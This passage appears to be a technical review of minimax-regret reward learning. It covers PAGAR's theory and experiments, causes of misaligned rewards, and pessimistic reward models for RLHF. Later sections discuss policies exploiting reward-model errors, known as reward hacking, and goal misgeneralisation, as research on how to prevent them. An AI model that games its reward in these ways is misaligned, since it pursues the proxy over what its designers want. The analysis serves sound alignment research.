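The reward $r_1$ is aligned, even though it puts B above A. The reward $r_2$ is misaligned, because D earns the most.

The theory uses two thresholds for each reward. The lower threshold, $\underline J(r)$, is the smallest return of any acceptable policy, which is 70 under $r_1$. The upper threshold, $\overline J(r)$, is the highest return such that no policy earning less ranks above a policy earning at least that much. Under $r_1$ it is 95, since A and B both rank above C and D. It can't be 100, because A earns less than B but ranks above it.

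### Using the expert to choose candidate rewards

The learner isn't given the set of acceptable policies, so it can't determine which rewards are aligned. Zhou and Li assume only that the expert is acceptable and performs well, though perhaps not optimally, under some aligned reward. They call this weak supervision.

Their first theorem relies on counting policies. They keep every reward under which at most $k$ policies, including the expert, do at least as well as the expert, and choose $k$ large enough to keep at least one aligned reward. If, under every reward kept, fewer than $|\Pi_{acc}|$ policies do at least as well as a given policy $\pi$, then $\pi$ must be acceptable, because all $|\Pi_{acc}|$ acceptable policies beat any unacceptable one under an aligned reward.

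If the robot's expert follows A, two policies do at least as well as the expert under $r_1$ (A and B) and two under $r_2$ (A and D). With $k=2$, the learner keeps both rewards. Three policies are acceptable, so A passes the test. B is acceptable but fails the test, because three policies (A, B and D) do at least as well as B under $r_2$.

A neural network can represent infinitely many policies, which makes counting impossible. Zhou and Li therefore switch to a tolerance and keep the rewards

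$$\mathcal R_E=\{r: J^*(r)-J(E,r)\le e\},$$

where $J(E,r)$ is the average return of the recorded demonstrations. Huang and colleagues used the same kind of set for their maximin method. Zhou and Li write it with a threshold $\delta=-e$ on the fit $F(r)=J(E,r)-J^*(r)$, so a reward stays in the set if $F(r)\ge\delta$. They call the best fit that any reward achieves $\delta^*$. The learner then chooses the policy whose largest regret over $\mathcal R_E$ is smallest.

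In the delivery example, A falls 5 short of the best return under both rewards, so $e=5$ keeps both. Because the two rewards fit equally well, a method that selects one by fit could select $r_2$. If it then plans for $r_2$, the robot throws parcels over the fence. Minimising worst-case regret selects A, so the robot copies the expert. A has a regret of 5 under either reward, and no mixture of the four policies has a smaller worst-case regret.

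### Two guarantees of acceptable behaviour

Two more theorems give conditions under which the exact minimax-regret policy, $\pi_P$, does well at the task. Both rely on the policy whose trajectories are closest to the demonstrations. Let $W_E$ be that closest distance, measured as a Wasserstein distance, and let $L_r$ be the most that a trajectory's return under $r$ can change per unit of distance. By the earlier bound for an imperfect copy, the closest copy's regret is at most

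$$c(r)=L_rW_E+e.$$

The first term is the copying error. Write $r^+$ for an aligned reward in $\mathcal R_E$ and $r^-$ for a misaligned one, and let

$$h(r^+)=J^*(r^+)-\overline J(r^+),\qquad m(r^+)=\overline J(r^+)-\underline J(r^+).$$

Here $h$ is the distance from the best return down to the upper threshold, and $m$ is the distance between the two thresholds. Under $r_1$, $h = 5$ and $m = 25$.

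**Weak acceptance.** Suppose $\mathcal R_E$ contains an aligned reward and

$$\max_{r^+}h(r^+)<\min_{r^+}m(r^+),$$

$$c(r^+)\le h(r^+)\ \text{ for every } r^+,\qquad c(r^-)<\min_{r^+}m(r^+)\ \text{ for every } r^-.$$

Then $J(\pi_P,r^+)\ge\underline J(r^+)$ for every aligned reward in the set. In words, the policy earns at least as much as the worst acceptable policy.

**Strong acceptance.** Suppose the set contains an aligned reward, the first inequality holds, and $c(r)\le\min_{r^+}h(r^+)$ for every reward in the set. Then $J(\pi_P,r^+)\ge\overline J(r^+)$ for every aligned reward, so the policy's return is in the range where a higher return reliably means a better policy.

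If the stated conditions hold, the closest copy's regret is below $\min m$ for every reward in the set. The minimax-regret policy $\pi_P$ has the smallest worst-case regret, so its regret is also below $\min m$ for all of them. But an unacceptable policy earns less than $\underline J(r^+)$ under an aligned reward $r^+$, so its regret under that reward is more than $h(r^+)+m(r^+)$. Therefore $\pi_P$ can't be unacceptable, which proves weak acceptance.

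The delivery example satisfies both theorems. The robot can copy the expert exactly, so $W_E=0$ and $c(r)=5$ for both rewards. This is no more than $h(r_1)=5$ and less than $m(r_1)=25$.

A designer can check little of this from the demonstrations:

| Condition | What it demands | Can demonstrations confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| The set contains an aligned reward | The expert does well under a reward that separates acceptable from unacceptable policies | No, because they don't show which other policies are acceptable |
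| $\max h<\min m$ | Aligned rewards rank the best policies mostly correctly | No, because this depends on the unknown ranking |
| Small $L_rW_E$ | The agent can behave much like the expert, and small differences cost little | Partly, by comparing the agent's trajectories with the recordings |
| Small $e$ | The expert is close to optimal under every reward in the set | The designer chooses $e$, but the limit it must stay below depends on the task |

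Zhou and Li argue that it is reasonable to expect the expert's policy to have low regret across the set. But the theorems' conditions are stronger, requiring $c(r^+)\le h(r^+)$, which means the closest copy already reaches the upper threshold under every aligned reward. So whenever either theorem applies, copying the demonstrations closely enough would also have been acceptable. The theorems show that minimising worst-case regret can avoid a failure caused by picking the wrong reward, but they don't describe a case where it succeeds and a good copy fails.

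The conditions also become harder to meet as the rewards get better. If $r_1$ gave 100 to A and 95 to B, it would rank all four policies correctly. The upper threshold would then equal the best return, so $h(r_1)=0$, and the theorems would apply only if the expert were exactly optimal and the copy lost nothing. The same happens in a pass-or-fail task where all acceptable policies rank equally, and Zhou and Li expect their theory to suit such tasks best.

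A simpler condition avoids this problem. By the same proof, weak acceptance follows if $c(r)$ is always smaller than the smallest value of $J^*(r^+)-\underline J(r^+)$. With the corrected reward, this condition is $5<100-70$. Using it still requires knowing how badly an acceptable policy can do.

### The protagonist, the antagonist and the reward searcher

Regan and Boutilier computed regret by planning exactly for each reward. PAGAR, short for Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward, trains three networks instead:

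- The protagonist $\pi_P$ is the policy that the designer will use.
- The antagonist $\pi_A$ tries to maximise the current reward, and its return stands in for the best achievable one.
- The reward searcher changes the reward to widen the gap $J(\pi_A,r)-J(\pi_P,r)$.

The pairing comes from 2020 work on environment design by Michael Dennis and coauthors. Their method fixes the reward and has an adversary build environments, such as mazes, in which the antagonist does much better than the protagonist. An impossible maze creates no gap between the two policies, because both fail in it. Zhou and Li apply the idea to rewards, where a reward under which every policy does badly also creates no gap.

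One iteration goes as follows:

1. Run both policies and record their trajectories.
2. Improve the antagonist by reinforcement learning on the current reward, using its own trajectories.
3. Improve the protagonist on the same reward, using its own trajectories and the antagonist's.
4. Adjust the reward to widen the gap, with a penalty if it explains the demonstrations too poorly.
5. Adjust the weight of the penalty.

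In step 3, the protagonist can learn from the antagonist's successes before it discovers them itself. The update weights each recorded action by how much more or less likely the protagonist is to take it, and limits how far this weight can move the policy in one step.

In step 4, subtracting one estimated return from the other proved too noisy. Zhou and Li instead compare the two policies' action probabilities in the states that one of them visited. For the antagonist's trajectories, the estimate is

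$$\mathbb E_{\pi_A}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(\frac{\pi_P(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_A(a_t\mid s_t)}-1\Big)r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Suppose that in some state the antagonist presses green 80% of the time and the protagonist does so 20% of the time. The bracket is $-0.75$ for green and $3$ for red. Multiplying by the antagonist's probabilities gives $-0.6$ and $0.6$, so the state contributes $0.6\,[r(\text{red})-r(\text{green})]$. The searcher minimises this by raising the reward for green and lowering it for red, which makes the protagonist's behaviour look worse. A similar estimate uses the protagonist's trajectories.

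Without a limit, the searcher could invent any reward that embarrasses the protagonist. The full objective therefore includes a penalty:

$$\min_r\;\widehat J(\pi_P,r)-\widehat J(\pi_A,r)+\lambda\,\big(\delta-F(r)\big),$$

where the hats mark estimates and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. A reward that fits the demonstrations worse than $\delta$ makes the last term positive. Training starts with a large $\lambda$, 1,000 in the experiments, to keep the reward in the set from the beginning.

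The fit $F$ can come from an existing adversarial method such as GAIL, where it is based on the discriminator's loss. In the maze experiments, Zhou and Li multiplied $\lambda$ by $\exp(\text{loss} - \text{target})$ after each iteration, so a loss 0.1 above the target raised $\lambda$ by about 11%. The target is a classifier's loss, not an amount of return, so a designer who knows that the expert's return is at most 5 below optimal can't convert that bound into a target.

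### How errors in the antagonist affect the result

The gap that the searcher tries to widen equals the regret only if the antagonist is optimal. In general,

$$J(\pi_A,r)-J(\pi_P,r)=\mathrm{Regret}(\pi_P,r)-\mathrm{Regret}(\pi_A,r).$$

In the two-route example, the expert's route earns 70 under $w_2$ and the other route earns 90. If both policies take the expert's route, the measured gap is zero even though the protagonist's regret is 20, so the searcher gains nothing by choosing $w_2$. More generally, the gap understates the protagonist's regret under a reward until the antagonist has learned to exploit that reward, so training can miss the rewards that are hardest to learn.

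A weak antagonist can also let implausible rewards into the set, because the algorithm estimates the expert's shortfall by comparing the demonstrations with the antagonist. Suppose that under some reward the other route earns 200 and the expert's route earns 70. The true shortfall is 130, but if the antagonist has not found the other route, the expert looks optimal.

Zhou and Li prove a bound on the error of their gap estimate, but the bound assumes that the antagonist is optimal under the current reward. For estimates on the protagonist's trajectories, the error is at most

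$$\frac{2\alpha\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state and $\epsilon$ is the largest advantage of any action, in absolute value. The experiments used $\gamma=0.99$. If the policies differ by only 1% and the largest advantage is 1, the error could be as large as 198, while the estimate itself can't exceed 2. The true error may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

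Training can also fail to settle on a compromise between rewards. Zhou and Li prove that worst-case regret is convex in the sense that a mixture of two policies has worst-case regret no higher than the same weighted average of their individual worst-case regrets. This doesn't make it convex in a neural network's weights. PAGAR also returns only the last protagonist policy, whereas Syed and Schapire's algorithm mixes the policies from every round. If the reward that maximises regret keeps changing during training, PAGAR's last policy may suit the latest reward instead of hedging between several.

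### How wide the set of rewards should be

The choice of $\delta$ matters even when the computation is exact. In ideal conditions for inverse reinforcement learning, setting $\delta=\delta^*$ gives the same policy as planning with the best-fitting reward. If that reward is aligned, Zhou and Li prove that a looser threshold is also safe, as long as $\delta^*-\delta$ is at most that reward's $h$. They also favour a threshold close to $\delta^*$ because of the strong acceptance theorem.

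In the paper's worked example, however, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning fails. An agent chooses between two actions and succeeds if it reaches a goal state at least half the time. Action 1 always leads to the goal. Action 2 leads to a side state, from which the agent reaches the goal only 24.8% of the time. The candidate rewards are weighted averages of a reward for being in the side state and a reward for being in the goal state. Given the demonstrations, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning puts all the weight on the side state, so the agent always takes action 2.

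$\delta^*$ is about 2.8 on the scale of the maximum-entropy objective. With a threshold near this value, the minimax-regret policy also takes action 2 every time. It succeeds only when the threshold is below 1.1, and a threshold that low admits many rewards that explain the demonstrations much less well.

A rough calculation, which ignores discounting and assumes that action 1 avoids the side state, shows why the set of rewards has to be so wide. An agent that takes action 2 spends 1.24 steps in the side state on average. If it takes action 2 with probability $p$, its regret is $1.24(1-p)$ when only the side state gives reward and $0.752p$ when only the goal does. If the set includes both extremes, worst-case regret is smallest where these are equal, at $p\approx0.62$, and the agent reaches the goal about 53% of the time. If the set excludes every reward with less than about 6% of its weight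 on the side state, the agent reaches the goal less than 50% of the time.

Even this success depends on the units. Halving the reward for the goal would raise $p$ to 0.77 and reduce the success rate to 42%.

Zhou and Li suggest starting with a narrow set and adjusting it according to how well the agent performs. Like Kim and colleagues' tolerances, this requires a way to score the agent that doesn't depend on the demonstrations.

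### Experiments in mazes

The first experiments used small grid worlds from MiniGrid, a standard set of test environments. In DoorKey, the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a target. In SimpleCrossing, it has to find a gap in a wall. The layout changed every episode, and the agent saw only a small area in front of it. Zhou and Li scored the agents with the environment's own reward, which is zero unless the agent reaches the target.

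Zhou and Li combined PAGAR with GAIL and with VAIL, a version of GAIL that limits how much information the discriminator can use. They compared these combinations with the original methods and IQ-Learn. Their smoothed learning curves show that, with 10 demonstrations, the PAGAR versions reached high returns after relatively little training. With a single demonstration, PAGAR combined with VAIL needed much less training than VAIL alone.

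Another experiment tested whether the choice of reward class mattered. The discriminator's outputs for the actions in a state had to sum to 1 in one version but not in the other. In both versions, PAGAR with GAIL learned DoorKey from fewer samples than GAIL alone.

In the transfer test, the agents received 10 demonstrations from mazes with one wall and had to learn policies for mazes with two walls, three walls or four rooms. Zhou and Li report that PAGAR beat the baselines in the mazes with two and three walls, but do not claim this for the maze with four rooms. They call the test zero-shot because it included no demonstrations from the new mazes, although the agents could practise in those mazes.

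Hedging should help most in this setting. A discriminator trained on one layout may reward details of that layout, such as the route to a particular gap, and the searcher can expose a protagonist that relies on them. However, the protagonist also learns from a second policy's trajectories, which might speed up exploration under any reward. The experiments don't separate these two explanations, but keeping both policies and training them on GAIL's ordinary reward could.

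### Experiments on simulated robots

In continuous control, the agent moves a simulated body by setting forces at its joints. Zhou and Li compared PAGAR with f-IRL, a method that learns a reward by matching the states the expert visits. The two methods reached about the same final returns, and PAGAR needed far fewer iterations on two of the four bodies, Ant and Walker2d. In tests with GAIL and VAIL, PAGAR again reached similar returns sooner, and on HalfCheetah it took half as many iterations.

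But each iteration of PAGAR runs two policies, so if each policy collects as many steps as GAIL's single policy, halving the number of iterations does not reduce the total number of steps.

These tests also provide little evidence about the width of the reward set. In the runs with GAIL and VAIL, Zhou and Li set the threshold to $\delta^*$ for every body except HalfCheetah with VAIL. In theory, that setting allows only the best-fitting rewards, so the searcher has little to hedge against. The method may have learned faster because of how it trained the networks.

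The last test was offline, so the agents could not practise and learned only from recordings of an expert and of random behaviour. Zhou and Li added PAGAR to RECOIL, an existing offline method, and averaged the results over four training runs with different random seeds. On the usual scale for these datasets, random behaviour scores 0 and a reference expert scores 100.

| Body | RECOIL | RECOIL with PAGAR |
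|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 106.87 ± 2.69 | 111.16 ± 0.51 |
| HalfCheetah | 80.84 ± 17.62 | 92.94 ± 0.10 |
| Walker2d | 108.40 ± 0.04 | 108.40 ± 0.12 |
| Ant | 113.34 ± 2.78 | 121 ± 5.86 |

The largest gain, 12.1 points on HalfCheetah, is the least certain. If the ranges are standard deviations, it is about 1.4 standard errors, compared with 3.1 for Hopper and 2.4 for Ant. The HalfCheetah results became much more consistent, but with four seeds, one bad run could account for most of the original spread.

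The table is also doubtful evidence for the effect of minimising worst-case regret. The offline version replaces the gap estimate with a heuristic term whose weight is fixed at 0.001. As published, its protagonist and antagonist maximise the same objective on the same data, so nothing in the objective makes one stronger than the other. The method also learns an explicit reward, which RECOIL doesn't, and this change alone might explain part of the improvement.

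### What the experiments leave untested

None of the neural-network experiments measured regret under the rewards in the set. Zhou and Li scored each agent with the environment's own reward, which shows whether the agent did the task well but not whether the searcher found the worst plausible reward. They also did not report how far the antagonist was from optimal, although both the gap and the reward constraint depend on that distance.

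They varied the threshold systematically only in the two-action example, where success depended heavily on it. The maze experiments used one threshold for GAIL and another for VAIL. A designer working on a new task would need to know how quickly performance falls when the threshold is wrong, and whether it is safer to set it too high or too low.

The baselines didn't include behaviour cloning either, so the results don't show how much of the performance requires a learned reward. The comparisons date from 2024, when GAIL was eight years old, and Li and colleagues' MB-AIL has since scored far higher than GAIL on the simulated humanoid. Outperforming GAIL is therefore weaker evidence than it once was.

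A more direct test would use an environment small enough for Regan and Boutilier's algorithm to find the exact minimax-regret policy, such as one with a few dozen states and a reward defined by a handful of features. Running PAGAR on the same set of rewards would show how close the protagonist comes to that policy and how much regret the antagonist misses.

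## Does worst-case regret correct a misaligned reward?

Zhou and Li present PAGAR as a remedy for misaligned rewards, but define success only for cases where the candidate set contains an aligned reward. Every worst-case bound on regret likewise depends on the true reward, the one that describes what the designer wants, being in the set $\mathcal R$. A designer can check this with two questions:

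1. Can the chosen class of rewards express the true reward?
2. Under the true reward, is the expert within the tolerance?

If both answers are yes, the bound holds. If either answer is no, the agent may still do well, but the bound doesn't apply.

Designers who can't write down the true reward can still check whether the set of rewards accounts for a particular failure, such as a car driving noisily past houses at night. If no reward in the set gives noisy driving a high regret, minimising worst-case regret does not penalise it.

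### Four causes of misalignment

A learned reward can be misaligned for several reasons. The examples in the table come from a system that learns from recordings of a taxi driver.

| Cause | Example | Is the true reward in the set? |
|---|---|---|
| The method chooses the wrong reward from a set that contains the right one | Speed and comfort both explain the driver's routes, and the method picks speed | Yes |
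| The reward class lacks a feature that matters | Passengers dislike noise, but no feature records it | No |
| The method has the wrong model of the expert | The driver avoids a new bridge because they haven't heard of it, and the method infers that bridges are bad | Only if the tolerance is wide enough |
| The designer's goal differs from the expert's | The driver takes long routes to raise the fare, and the designer wants cheap trips | Only if the tolerance is wide enough |

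Minimising worst-case regret directly addresses the first problem, because the agent no longer depends on a single choice of reward. The other three problems can put the true reward outside the set of rewards being considered.

### Widening the set, and missing the true reward

In the two-route example, with a tolerance of 25, the agent takes the expert's route with probability $p=1/3$ and has a worst regret of 6.67. Suppose the designer suspects that the expert is worse than this tolerance allows and raises it to 60. The set can now include a reward $w_3$ under which the expert's route earns 0 and the other route earns 60. The regrets under $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are $10(1-p)$, $20p$ and $60p$. The worst regret is smallest when $10(1-p)=60p$, so $p$ falls to 1/7 and the worst regret rises to 8.57.

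In this example, widening the set cuts the policy's loss from 20 to 8.57 if $w_3$ is the true reward, and raises it only from 6.67 to 8.57 if $w_1$ is.

With the tolerance back at 25, adding a third route that earns 50 under both $w_1$ and $w_2$ doesn't change the agent's policy or the bound, because the other route beats the third under both rewards. But if the true reward gives each of the first two routes 20 and the third route 100, the expert is 80 below optimal. The true reward is then outside the set, and would be even with a tolerance of 60. The bound of 6.67 therefore doesn't apply, and the agent earns 20 on every trip, for an actual regret of 80.

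If the designer had set the tolerance to 80 and added this reward to $w_1$ and $w_2$, the agent would take the third route about 61% of the time, with a worst regret of about 31. But this is possible only if the reward class can express what makes the third route better.

Leaving the true reward out of the set does less harm if the set contains a reward close to it. Suppose some reward in the set gives every policy a return within $\eta$ of its return under the true reward, and let $\delta$ be the agent's worst regret over the set. Under the true reward, the best return is at most $\eta$ higher than under that nearby reward, and the agent's return is at most $\eta$ lower, so the true regret is at most $\delta+2\eta$. With $\eta=3$, the bound of 6.67 becomes 12.67.

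### Features that the reward class leaves out

If no feature records noise, two routes that differ only in noise have the same return under every reward in the class. If the noisy route is also a minute faster, and every reward in the set favours speed, the agent takes the noisy one. Considering more rewards from the same class doesn't help, because none of them depends on noise. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* recounts a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Under certain assumptions, optimising a reward that omits some relevant features can produce a policy that is arbitrarily bad under the full reward.

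A missing feature can even make minimax regret worse than copying the expert. Suppose $w_2$ is correct except that it omits quietness, which adds 50 to the value of the expert's route. The expert's route earns 120 and the other route 90, so the expert was optimal and appeared to fall short by 20 under $w_2$ only because of the omission. The minimax-regret agent takes the other route two thirds of the time and loses 20 on average, while a copy of the expert loses nothing.

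A designer can avoid choosing features by allowing a separate reward for every state-action pair, but the state must still record noise. This larger class of reward functions also leaves more of them plausible, which tends to raise the smallest achievable worst-case regret.

### A wrong model of the expert

Inverse reinforcement learning relies on a model of how the expert's goals produce its behaviour. In the same paper, Skalse and Abate study how wrong this model can be before the inferred reward becomes unreliable, assuming unlimited data. They count the inferred reward as reliable if it has the same optimal policies as the true reward or, under a stricter standard, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

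| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal expert | None | None |
| Boltzmann expert | Any pattern of mistakes in which the expert tries every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong noise level |
| Expert who maximises reward plus a randomness bonus | No simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus |

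The Boltzmann model is therefore fairly robust to error if the designer needs only an optimal policy for the original environment. But none of the three models is robust to a mistake about the expert's discount factor or the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of the rewards' magnitude. They prove that, however small the mistake, this distance can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5.

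For example, suppose the expert can give up 100 units of reward now to receive 111 at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the trade is worth $0.9\times111-100=-0.1$, so the expert declines. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.91 and an optimal expert infers that the later reward is at most $100/0.91\approx109.9$, which excludes the true reward of 111.

A tolerance can bring the true reward back into the set. With a discount factor of 0.91, declining the deal loses 1.01, so a tolerance of 1.01 is enough. That loss is small compared with the payments, but a measure that ignores the size of rewards can still give a large distance. Poiani and colleagues' bound for an expert with a different discount factor also shrinks to zero as the two factors converge, provided the rewards are bounded.

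Skalse and Abate also prove that, for any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann model, a slight change to the observed policy can lead to a completely wrong inferred reward. But they point out that the proof uses only rewards very close to zero, which a real expert is unlikely to have, and suggest excluding these by requiring rewards to have some minimum size. They also cite 2021 experiments by Chan and coauthors, who found that a wrong model of a person can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that a better model reduces them.

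A tolerance is less useful against large systematic mistakes. Suppose the expert doesn't know that the third route exists. If the learner compares the expert with all three routes, it finds a shortfall of 80 under the true reward and excludes that reward. If it compares the expert only with the two routes the expert knew about, the shortfall is zero and the true reward stays in the set. Freedman and coauthors showed in 2020 that a wrong assumption about a person's options can sometimes be catastrophic for reward inference.

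### Separating goals from mistakes

A learner that doesn't assume a model can't separate the expert's goals from the expert's mistakes using behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward and a planner, a function that turns any reward into a policy. Any reward fits any behaviour, because the planner might ignore the reward entirely.

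In the two rooms, where the expert always presses green, all of these explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Presses green whatever the reward is | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for pressing green |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for pressing green |

With no restrictions on the planner, the set of plausible rewards contains every reward. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and coauthors that covers this case. If rewards can be anything between −1 and 1, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the largest regret possible, so minimax regret can't do better than that, whatever the demonstrations contain. In a single choice between two buttons, always pressing the same one has a worst-case regret of 2, and pressing each half the time reduces it to 1.

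Scientists usually prefer the simpler of competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Any program that describes a correct pair can also produce the person's policy, and a few more lines turn that policy into any of the three explanations in the table. Those three explanations are therefore almost as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds very little to the program's length, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite.

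Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic account of a person would be more complex than the three trivial ones, because it would have to describe the person's biases precisely. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They present this claim about complexity as a conjecture, and their results depend on what counts as a reasonable programming language.

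Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that the task can be done with a few assumptions that don't come from observation, which they call normative assumptions. People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must share such assumptions.

A tolerance is an assumption of this kind. Under a reward of −1 for each green press, the expert in the two rooms earns −2 when it could have earned 0. Any tolerance below 2 excludes this reward, but we can't confirm from the demonstrations that the tolerance is right. A learner can instead try to learn the planner from data, but Skalse and Abate report that Shah and coauthors had significant practical difficulties when they tried this in 2019.

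### When the designer wants something else

Even a method that models the expert perfectly learns only the expert's goals. If a taxi driver takes detours to raise the fare, a method that correctly infers this goal will learn to take detours. Kim and colleagues warn that reward learning can inherit biases and systematic errors from the demonstrations.

A designer can sometimes avoid this problem by defining the tolerance in terms of their own goal. The expert doesn't have to share that goal, only to do reasonably well at it. If the detours cost passengers at most £2 per trip, a tolerance of 2 keeps the passengers' reward in the set, whatever the driver's motives. The designer still has to know how much the detours cost.

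### Low average error and high regret

Developers often test a learned reward by measuring its average error on new data. In 2024, Fluri and coauthors proved that a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret. But they also showed that, for any fixed level of error, optimising the learned reward can lead to high regret for some realistic data distributions. They found similar problems when a penalty kept the policy close to a reference policy.

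Suppose there are 1,000 possible answers to a question, each equally common in the data, and the best is worth 0.9. The learned reward is exact for all but one answer, which gets 1 instead of its true value of 0. The average error is only 0.001, but an agent that maximises the learned reward chooses the bad answer every time and has a regret of 0.9. If the average error were 0.00001, no answer's value could be wrong by more than 0.01, so the regret would be at most 0.02.

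*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), which studies how to choose among a language model's sampled answers, likewise starts from the premise that regret can't be small unless the reward model is accurate enough. A worst-case method offers some protection even when the reward model isn't that accurate. If the set contains every reward that fits the data about as well as the learned one, it includes a reward that values the bad answer at 0, so an agent that always chooses this answer has high worst-case regret.

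### Pessimistic rewards for language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on a reward that predicts which of two answers people prefer. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, add a worst-case step before the final training. Their method, PET, solves

$$\min_r\max_\pi\big[J(\pi,r)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},r)\big]+\beta L(r),$$

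where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy, $L(r)$ measures how badly the reward predicts people's choices, and $\beta$ is a weight. The comparison with a fixed policy makes this a form of expert-relative regret, and the penalty $\beta L(r)$ does the work of a set of plausible rewards. PET repeats three steps:

1. Sample 64 answers to each question and keep the one with the highest reward.
2. Lower the reward of these answers relative to the reference policy's answers.
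3. Keep the reward consistent with people's recorded choices.

Xu and colleagues then trained Pythia-1b, a language model with about a billion parameters, to summarise posts. A second language model compared its summaries with ones written by people. The table shows how often the second model chose Pythia's summary over the human one.

| Reward | With a penalty for leaving the reference policy | Without the penalty |
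|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic (PET) | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Unlike the pessimistic reward, the ordinary reward failed badly when the policy could exploit it freely. But developers normally use the penalty, and PET gained only 0.6 percentage points over that standard method. It did better on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where it scored 98.3 and the best of the other methods scored 95.0.

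In the film-review task, the same language model supplied the preference labels and judged the results, so the experiment did not test a case where the designer's goal differs from the expert's. The paper's theorem also assumes that the true reward is in the reward class, and it compares the trained policy only with policies that the data cover well.

A simpler method trains several reward models and gives each answer the lowest of their scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes this method along with two others, which use the average score or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Taking the lowest score is more cautious than maximin return, because a different model can set the score for each answer. Suppose two models give answer A scores of 9 and 1, give answer B scores of 1 and 9, and both give answer C a 4. The lowest scores are 1, 1 and 4, so the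 method picks C. Maximin return would instead choose A or B with equal probability, which earns 5 on average under either model.

Like maximin return, the lowest score depends on constants that the data don't determine. Adding 10 to all of one model's scores leaves its predictions unchanged, but the other model's score may then be the lowest for every answer. PET avoids this by subtracting the reference policy's score.

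Eisenstein and coauthors found in 2023 that ensembles of reward models reduce the exploitation of reward errors but don't eliminate it, because the models often share those errors. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) derives a lower bound on true performance by assuming that the learned reward is the true reward plus Gaussian noise. That assumption fails when every model ignores the same feature, because the resulting error is systematic.

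Other methods change what the worst case covers or collect more data:

- *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) protects against changes in the data distribution.
- *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) trains a policy against an uncertain reward model and keeps collecting new preferences. Its bound on the total regret over $K$ rounds grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt K$, so the average regret per round falls.
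- *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) continues the adversarial imitation approach. The reward for an answer is a judge's estimate of the probability that it is the reference answer.

Minimising regret against the best policy for each reward, as PAGAR does, would be a different experiment from any of these.

### Hedging around an imperfect reward

A designer's hand-written reward may be only roughly right. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) treat such a reward as a proxy for the true one and consider the set of all rewards that have a stated correlation $\rho$ with the proxy across the state-action pairs that a reference policy visits. These rewards can be any function of the state and action, so the set can include ones that depend on features the proxy ignores.

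All the rewards in the set give the reference policy the same return. Maximising the worst-case return is therefore the same as minimising worst-case expert-relative regret, with the reference policy as the expert. Liu and colleagues scale the rewards to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference policy. If a policy's average proxy reward is $x$, its worst-case return is

$$\rho x-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-x^2},$$

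where $\chi^2$ measures how much the policy's visits differ from the reference policy's.

Suppose $\rho=0.5$, the reference policy takes four actions equally often, and the proxy gives the first two a reward of 1 and the others −1. A policy that always takes action 1 has $x=1$ and $\chi^2=3$, so its worst-case return is −0.72. Alternating between actions 1 and 2 also gives $x=1$, but $\chi^2=1$ and the worst-case return is 0.5. The true reward might be bad for one of these two actions, but the correlation limits how bad their average reward can be.

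In five test environments, the method had better worst-case returns than ORPO, an earlier method that optimises the proxy with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The guarantee still requires the true reward to be in the set, so the designer has to know the correlation. It also covers only policies that stay within the states and actions the reference policy visits, because the correlation doesn't limit how bad others can be.

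### Goal misgeneralisation with a known reward

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Suppose a designer rewards a simulated mouse for reaching cheese, and the cheese is almost always in the top-left corner of the maze. A mouse that learns to go to the corner does well in training but ignores cheese anywhere else. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses worst-case regret to prevent goal misgeneralization. In its setting, the designer knows the true reward and the adversary chooses the maze, so the problem differs from all four causes of a misaligned reward.

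They call a maze distinguishing if pursuing the wrong goal there can reduce the true return by more than some amount $C$. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and such mazes make up a share $\alpha$ of the training mazes and $\beta$ of those the agent meets later. Ordinary training aims to maximise the average return, but in practice it finds a policy only within some $\epsilon$ of the best. They prove that if $\alpha\le\epsilon$, this policy can pursue the wrong goal everywhere and lose more than $\beta C$ on average after training. With $\alpha=1\%$, for example, pursuing the wrong goal lowers the average training return by at most 0.01, so a method that is accurate to within 0.01 may not correct it.

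A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum can't fail in this way. The second theorem shows that it loses at most $\epsilon$ on average under any distribution over the same mazes.

This guarantee is much stronger than any guarantee for an unknown reward, because the agent can see which maze it is in. A single policy can go to the cheese in every maze, so the smallest worst-case regret is zero. An agent that can't observe which reward is true may have to compromise, as in the two-route example.

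The experiments used three kinds of maze:

| Maze | True goal | Goal that usually leads to the same behaviour |
|---|---|---|
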